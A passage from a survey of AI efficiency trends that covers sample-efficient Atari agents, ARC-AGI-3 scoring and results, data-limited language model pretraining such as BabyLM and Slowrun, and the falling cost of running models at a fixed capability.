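| Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6× to 2.3× |
| Robot control from exact positions (MuJoCo simulator) | 5 to 24 months | 1.4× to 5.3× |
| Robot control from images (DeepMind Control Suite) | 4 to 9 months | 2.5× to 8× |

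The fastest rates are the least reliable, because they come from the image-based benchmark, which dates only from 2018. Dorner points out that if the trend continued, an agent would learn one of the benchmark's walking tasks from a single frame within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

Some of the progress came from researchers paying more attention to sample efficiency. Researchers made Rainbow, an Atari agent from 2017, more than ten times as sample-efficient on a smaller set of games by retuning it, mainly by having it update its network more often. A study based on published curves counts this as progress in the year of the retuning, although the algorithm was older.

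Meanwhile, the largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold between 2015 and 2020, from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. At 60 frames a second, that is an increase from 39 days of play to 48 years. The best median score doubled every 12 months with no limit on frames, but only every 23 months with 200 million frames. Dorner concludes that roughly half the progress in scores came from using more experience.

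### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark instead fixes the amount of experience and compares scores. An agent gets 100,000 steps of four frames each in each of 26 games, or 111 minutes of play per game. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, note that the professional tester who set the human scores had about the same amount of practice.

To combine the games, researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%:

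Normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, for example, random play earns 1.7 points and the human tester earned 30.5, according to the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An agent with 59.3 points beats random play by twice the tester's margin, so it scores 200%. Very high percentages in a few easy games can inflate the mean, so researchers also report the median or the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results.

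| Agent | Steps per game | Score relative to the human tester |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 50 million | 220% mean, 96% median |
| SimPLe (2020) | 100,000 | 14% median |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 100,000 | 194% mean, 109% median |
| BBF (2023) | 100,000 | Above 100% interquartile mean |

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human average with so little experience. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives slightly different scores in its results section, 190% and 116%, but either pair is close to DQN's result, which took 500 times as much data. Averaged over the time since DQN, the required experience halved every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's range for Atari. However, the 26 games are a favourable selection because they do not require advanced exploration or memory.

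Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, performed about as well as EfficientZero but took at most a quarter of the computing time. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still listed *EfficientZero V2* (2024), a successor to EfficientZero, as the best on the benchmark.

### How agents learn more from each step

EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts what will happen after each possible action. Before every move, it uses the model to search through many imagined sequences of actions. This lets it test a bad action without using a step in the real game.

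Such a model is hard to train from two hours of play because the reward is a single number, often zero. Ye and colleagues added an auxiliary prediction task to provide more feedback. The agent compresses each frame into a list of at least a few hundred numbers, predicts the list for the next frame, and compares its prediction with the list it computes when that frame arrives.

EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one, because the total is easier to predict. In Pong, for example, it is hard to tell exactly when a player will lose the point, but easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball.

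BBF does not plan with a model, although it uses a similar auxiliary task. It gains much of its efficiency by reusing old experience. Like DQN, it stores past steps in memory and trains on samples from them, but it updates its network eight times per step, while DQN updates once every four steps. Over 100,000 steps, BBF makes 800,000 updates and DQN makes 25,000.

Training so often on so little experience can make a network fit its earliest games too closely. BBF therefore resets part of its network every 40,000 updates. It returns the final layers to random values and moves the layers that process the image halfway towards random values. The agent keeps its stored experience, so it can relearn from all of it, including the later, more skilful play.

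The resets and other safeguards against overfitting also let BBF benefit from a larger network. The network has 15 layers instead of DQN's three convolutional layers, and each is four times the standard width. The agent BBF was based on stopped improving when its network was widened past one to two times the standard width.

### What the savings cost in computing

By Dorner's figures, DQN trained for 9.5 days on 50 million steps, or about 0.016 seconds per step. BBF takes about six hours for 100,000 steps, or 0.22 seconds per step, on a much newer chip. Each BBF step takes about 13 times as long, but BBF uses 500 times fewer steps, so the whole run is about 38 times shorter.

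Once an agent is already efficient, further savings can be expensive. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested two ways to enlarge BBF, using two updates per step to limit the cost:

| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 84% | 1× |
| BBF with one much wider network | 210 million | 72% | 14× |
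| Five BBF networks that average their estimates | 195 million | 96% | 8× |

Simply widening the network made the agent worse. Averaging five networks reduced the noise in their estimates of which actions would lead to reward, but it raised the score by only 12 percentage points for an eightfold increase in computing time. Using one network and making eight updates per step instead of two looks like a better use of computing time. It requires four times as many updates, and in the original experiments it gave a score above 100%.

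Such a trade can make sense for a robot that wears out, but rarely for a game that runs in a simulator.

### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system acquires new skills given what it already knew and how much experience it had. On this view, a high score at chess is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training.

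Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. The benchmark has 135 small puzzle games, each played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. They receive no instructions, so they have to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. The count of actions therefore includes exploration as well as the final solution.

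Agents can compute for any length of time between actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that these rules do not penalize internal computation.

The foundation compares the agent's number of actions on each level, a, with a human baseline, h. The baseline is the median among people who completed that level the first time they saw the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule:

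Level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The square penalizes waste heavily, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. Later levels are harder and count for more, with level 1 weighted once, level 2 twice, and so on. In this invented example, the human baseline is ten actions on every level:

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
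|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agent's score for the game is 4.15 divided by the total weight of 15, or 28%. A second cap limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so an agent cannot make up for an unfinished game by playing the early levels quickly. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

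An agent can fall somewhat short of human efficiency on a level and still score 100%, although the foundation describes that score as matching human efficiency on every level. For example, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best models scored 0.5% or less. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

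| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Most of the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The OpenAI and Google models got their best scores with an adapter. OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). An agent that forgets why it made a move has to take more actions to find out again, so this test of learning also partly measures memory.

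ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, but it found that a leading model generally needs about as few actions as a person once it understands a game's rules.

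The model needs little experience but a lot of computing. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Systems that use less compute can also do well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on an open model that scored 75.6% on a public leaderboard, using one chip for nine hours. The agent does not train its network on the test games. It tries a few actions at a time and records the rules it has confirmed or ruled out in files that it consults later. The Atari agents instead learned through hundreds of thousands of network updates. This agent's approach works without them because the model starts with so much prior knowledge.

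### Whether the comparison with people is fair

A person who plays Breakout for the first time already knows that balls bounce and that a paddle can block them. An Atari 100k agent starts with a random network and has to learn even this from the screen. The benchmark gives both two hours of practice, but that is the agent's entire experience, while the human tester was an adult and a professional. If people scored higher on this test, it would therefore not prove that they have a better learning algorithm. For the same reason, EfficientZero's result is more impressive than its score of 109% suggests.

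To reduce this problem, *ARC-AGI-3* limits its games to what psychologists call core knowledge. Players need to understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers avoided similarities to existing games. This removes some of the advantage of growing up in a particular culture, but people and machines still don't start equal, because adults have used core knowledge all their lives and language models have trained on enormous amounts of text.

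The action count excludes all that earlier learning. It is a useful measure of how quickly a trained system adapts to a new game, but not of how much experience the system needed to reach that point. A developer could improve the score by training a model on thousands of similar games, and the model would then appear more efficient.

The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in the benchmark, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation keeps most of the games private and deliberately makes them different from the public ones. A model therefore can't do well on them just by memorizing the public games, but companies can still train on large numbers of invented games that require the same skills.

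A typical member of the public would score well below 100% against the human baseline, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, according to the data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

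On the other hand, people trying to save actions could probably manage with fewer than the test suggests. Participants had 90 minutes for a series of games and earned a bonus for each one they finished, which rewarded speed more than careful planning. They also had no scratch pad, while even the standard harness lets a model keep notes.

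## How much text language models need

A language model gets most of its prior knowledge from text, and it needs far more text than a person does. According to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words at 1.4 tokens per word, which is at the top of that range. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), current models typically train on trillions of words, so the ratio is now above 10,000.

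Part of the gap between models and children comes from what they learn. A large model learns facts, computer code and dozens of languages, while a child learns one or two languages. The child also has sight and conversation to help.

### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is a yearly contest, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a collection of child-directed speech, children's stories, film subtitles, dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can assemble their own.

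In 2024, models that reread the text more often did better, which favoured teams with more chips. Since 2025 the organisers have therefore limited total reading to ten times the word limit (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules still don't limit FLOP, so a team can use more compute by training a larger model.

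One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a grammatical detail, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover world knowledge, keeping track of objects moved between boxes, and language understanding after fine-tuning. A separate score measures how humanlike a model is, for example whether people read more slowly at words the model assigned a low probability.

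These are the language-task scores from 2025:

| Model | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained by the organisers | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry of 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT learns from two tasks, predicting the next token and filling in hidden ones. The 2025 winner in the Strict-Small track also learns to fill in hidden tokens, but the ones it predicts least accurately are hidden more often. The winner in the Strict track was a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct text with random tokens missing. It did not beat GPT-BERT. The most popular approach was to present the text in a planned order, such as from easy to hard, but changes to the training task or the network design worked better.

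The table allows a rough estimate of how much text a method saves, though contest scores do not measure this directly. GPT-BERT and the 2025 winner both scored higher with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million, a saving of more than 10×. The organisers describe their GPT-2 baseline as naively trained, so the saving would probably be smaller against a well-tuned one.

The results also suggest that the gap between children and models is much smaller for grammar than for other skills. On BLiMP, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These models remained well below people on language understanding. A paper at the contest's workshop also found that they fall far short of children at recognizing when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation. They also can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt.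 Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

The 2026 contest added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a Transformer with a modified attention mechanism that beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests in the Strict track. It ranked only sixth or seventh of 55 entries when the paper was written. A separate Chinese contest allowed 102 million words and any number of passes over them. The winning model also learned to predict how characters are pronounced, which gave it a second task to learn from the same text, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026).

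### Repeating the same text

A developer with a fixed compute budget usually gains most from training on new text, so compute-efficient training uses each token only once. After one pass, a model could still learn much more from the same text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much more. With only 100 million tokens, they got the best results from 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the text as in compute-efficient training. This cut the loss by more than half but took thousands of times as much compute.

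The first few repetitions are almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have the same effect:

Effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repetition loses its value.

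| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 64 | 15.8 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Going from 16 passes to 64 quadruples the compute but adds only half as much effective text again.

This formula wrongly implies that extra passes never do harm. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorize it, and its loss on other text rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula's optimum is 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new formula's is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. In training runs of both, the larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and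 the smaller one 19.3.

The number of useful passes also depends on scale. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that R* falls as models get larger and as they have more text per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and 2 for one with 3 billion. For a model of Chinchilla's size it gives 0.6, so even unlimited repetition would be worth only 60% more text. That last figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million parameters, but it is a reason to doubt that savings measured on small models carry over to large ones.

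### Training with unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They first tuned the usual approach of making repeated passes over the text and using larger models. Beyond a certain point, both increased the loss.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and so discourages memorization. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 cuts their overfitting penalty by about 70%. With strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues' models kept improving with size up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

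They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learns different features of the same text.

The study's headline result is that the combined methods need 5.17 times less data. Kim and colleagues derived it from a series of fitted curves:

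1. For each of four model sizes, they trained ensembles of up to five models, fitted a curve to the losses and estimated the loss of an infinitely large ensemble.
2. They fitted another curve to those four estimates to find the loss if each model were also infinitely large. The result was 3.17.
3. They trained the usual recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to its losses.
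4. On that curve, they found the amount of text at which the usual recipe would reach 3.17. It was about 1.03 billion tokens, or 5.17 times 200 million.

| Method, using 200 million tokens | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09× | Trained model |
| The same, infinitely large | 2.29× | Fitted limit |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75× | Trained models |
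| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 5.17× | Limit of fitted limits |

The 3.75× figure is more reliable because it comes from an ensemble that was actually trained. The 5.17× figure is sensitive to small errors in the estimated limit. If the true limit were 3.27 instead of 3.17, the saving would be about 3.7×.

Even the smaller saving takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times what a compute-efficient recipe would use on the same text. The extra compute needed to run an ensemble is easier to avoid. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one with 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the improvement.

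Their fitted curves predict that the saving would stay about the same with more text. But they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Chinchilla's training data, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the part of the saving due to repetition would shrink.

### Slowrun and other work from 2026

Slowrun is a public contest that reverses the idea of the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants get a fixed sample of 100 million tokens from FineWeb and essentially unlimited compute, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. In *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), the contest's organisers report a data saving of about 12.9×.

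Their method saves a copy of a 1.8-billion-parameter model after every two passes through the text. Each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. The final system combines the copies, giving more weight to those that complement one another.

| Method | Total passes | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of eight models | 256 | 3.048 | About 10× |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | About 12× |
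| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | About 12.9× |

Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a tuned recipe that already repeated the text, while Slowrun uses a different baseline, so the difference between their results doesn't mean that data efficiency more than doubled after Kim and colleagues' study. An ordinary ensemble already gives a 10× data saving over Slowrun's baseline, so q0's new techniques account for only a small part of the total. Its best result at 256 passes also requires running 128 copies of the model for every token, although 16 copies do almost as well.

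Comparisons with poorly tuned models have misled researchers in this field before. Several studies found that diffusion models learn more from repeated text than ordinary language models do. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this finding with the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model. The paper also found that hiding random tokens in an ordinary model's input helps it, but only as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text would.

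### Obstacles to a yearly rate

These savings are hard to turn into a trend like the one for training compute, because each study has its own baseline, text and limit on passes. BabyLM has run for four years, but its organisers have changed the rules and tests. GPT-BERT can be compared fairly with the 2025 entries because the organisers retrained it under the new limit on passes. In that year, the best score rose by one point with 10 million words and not at all with 100 million.

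The regression by Ho and colleagues implies that the data needed for the same performance falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year, but it cannot reliably separate better use of data from better use of parameters or from better text.

Developers of large models have mostly tried to save compute, not text, so their published results show how well a model did with the text its developer chose, not how little text would have been enough. To measure how the amount of text needed has changed, researchers would have to train models with each year's best methods on the same small dataset, with as much compute as they can use, and compare the results.

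### When text is the scarcer resource

Text is already scarce in many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian is on the order of 100 million tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as scarce.

English web text could become a constraint too. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times as much compute needs about twice as much text. A one-time fivefold reduction in the text needed would offset about two and a half years of that growth.

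Data-efficient training has a more immediate use with specialized text. Kim and colleagues trained an existing Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the larger run used the dataset's original training settings. With 4 billion tokens, changing only the batch size raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might also have improved the larger run.

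Saving data is most worthwhile when people have to produce it. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 expert demonstrations at $100 each, plus $10,000 of computing. A method that needs a fifth of the demonstrations but 20 times the computing lowers the total from $1.01 million to $400,000. If the examples were free web pages, the same method would raise the total from $10,000 to $200,000.

Real-world trials also take time. A robot that needs one minute per attempt takes a week to make 10,000 attempts, and faster chips don't reduce that time.

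## What it costs to run a model at a fixed level of capability

Companies charge for most language models by the token and publish their prices. Researchers use these prices to measure inference efficiency by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

### Following the cheapest model

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat. Its researchers took each new record score as a threshold. They went through later models in order of release, kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. Companies charge different prices for tokens a model reads and tokens it writes, so the researchers averaged the two, weighting tokens read three times as heavily.

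Prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50×. These three cases show where the spread comes from:

| Score to match | First price per million tokens | Last price | Record-low prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | $2.00 (March 2023) | $0.07 (October 2024) | 6 | 9× |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 6 | 40× |
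| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 4 | About 900× |

The fastest rate is extrapolated to a full year from four models released within seven months. Even the 40× rate overstates how fast prices fell. The actual prices in that row fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 26× a year. The trend line gives a higher rate because it starts above the first price and ends below the last.

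The fastest declines all began after January 2024. When the researchers excluded earlier data, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. They warned that such rates might not last, and that developers seemed to have tuned models more to benchmarks since 2024.

### From falling prices to better algorithms

A price can fall because a model takes less computing to run, but also because chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, which gave the cost of running the whole test. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this formula:

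log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The score is on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. For their main results, the researchers left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score. For GPQA Diamond, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Among all the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell 5.32× a year.
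2. Among open models alone, it fell 4.60× a year. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers attribute the difference between the two rates, a factor of about 1.2, to shrinking profit margins.
3. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43 a year. Dividing 4.60 by 1.43 leaves 3.22×, which they attribute to better algorithms.

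The third step seems to contain a small error. The researchers took the hardware figure from an Epoch AI analysis titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies a factor of 1.3, but they treated it as a 30% fall in cost, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. With 1.3, the algorithmic gain is 3.5× a year rather than 3.22×. Tadepalli describes the hardware gain as about 1.3× but still uses 3.22× for the algorithmic gain.

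The second step matters more. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, costs fell 11.7× a year among all models but only 4.7× among open ones. These rates differ by a factor of 2.5, rather than 1.2. Shrinking profit margins could explain the gap, but companies with closed models may also have found better methods. The final result is nearly the same on both benchmarks because the rates for open models are close.

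The 3.22× estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. It also depends on excluding models that earlier ones had beaten. Across all open models, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed.

A study of energy use, cited as support, found a 3.1× gain from better models between 2023 and 2025, which is only about 1.8× per year.

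As in the earlier Epoch AI analysis, how fast costs fall depends heavily on the score. They fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The part of the decline attributed to algorithms also includes gains from better training data and distillation.

### Figures from 2026

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, across different models and reasoning settings. That cost has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year.

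*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an early OpenAI o3 model from January 2025 that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). The cost fell 725-fold in under 18 months, or about 80× a year, which is far from typical.

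Much of the saving probably came from shorter answers. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives Luna's list price as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens, so Luna must have answered with hardly any written reasoning.

A cheap model that matches an expensive one on one test may not match it on others. Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model, released eleven weeks earlier. Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on the other 14. On a test of recalling details from long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

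Economists who look at the whole market find much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) relates the list prices of 500 models to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds a fall of about 70% a year, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

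| Study | Period | What the researchers followed | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Token price of the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9× to 900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5× to 12× |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13× |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | Token price, adjusted for capability | 3.3× |
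| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price, adjusted for capability | 1.7× |

A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months sees prices fall at roughly the rates in the first three rows. The last two rows cover models across the market, including many that cost more than equally capable alternatives. Both economic studies found that companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. The price of a given level of capability falls because companies release better models at similar prices, so a buyer who stays with an old model saves little.

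Zhu's rate also depends on the capability scale. Dropping six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them. That change removed about half of the measured decline under two of the three statistical treatments Zhu tried.

Posted prices alone are less informative because they don't hold capability fixed. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

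### Parameters needed for a fixed score

Prices include profit margins, so researchers can instead compare quantities such as parameter count. A dense model that matches another's score with half the parameters costs about half as much to run.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with a quantity they call capability density:

Density = effective parameters / actual parameters

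A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. To estimate it, the researchers trained small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on benchmark answers. They used other open models to convert loss into a score. If a 7-billion-parameter model gets a score that a reference model would need 14 billion parameters to reach, its density is 14 divided by 7, or 2.

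Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, growing about 12× a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. The researchers call this trend the densing law and note that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

One objection is that density does not account for the amount of training text. The calculation assumes that the reference model trains on one trillion tokens, so a small model trained on ten trillion looks denser even if its developer used no new methods.

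The law also doesn't hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, could recall. Ten times as many parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points every year. They gained about 1.6, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Density did rise on reasoning benchmarks over the same period, so developers seem to have found ways to fit more skill, but not more facts, into each parameter.

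### Making each token cheaper

Engineers can lower the cost of a token by giving the model fewer parameters, using fewer of them at a time, storing less in memory, or keeping the chips from sitting idle.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network called the router picks a few groups of parameters ("experts") to use for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. The reduction in arithmetic at a fixed capability is smaller, because a dense model with 30 billion parameters would normally perform better. The chips also have to hold all 30 billion parameters in memory, so the design helps most when many people use the model at once.

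Gundlach and colleagues found that the cheapest open models were mostly mixture-of-experts models at higher GPQA Diamond scores and dense models at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often also newer, so their design may not be why they were cheaper.

**Attention memory.** To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, a Transformer stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for each earlier token. This store is the key-value cache:

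Bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

In the original design, each of the attention layer's parallel units, or heads, has its own keys and values. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set, and grouped-query attention makes small groups share. For an invented model with 64 layers, 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens would be:

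| Design | Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 64 | 210 GB |
| Grouped-query attention | 8 | 26 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 3.3 GB |

A chip can serve more users at once if the cache of keys and values is smaller. Sharing one set of keys and values across all attention heads shrinks the cache, but Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it made models somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, recovered most of the lost performance while keeping memory use low.

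The cache matters most for agents, which may work through very long texts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, explains that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory. Reusing the cache also saves computation. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its history. If the model rereads the whole history at every step, it processes 2.55 million tokens in total, compared with 100,000 if it reuses the cache.

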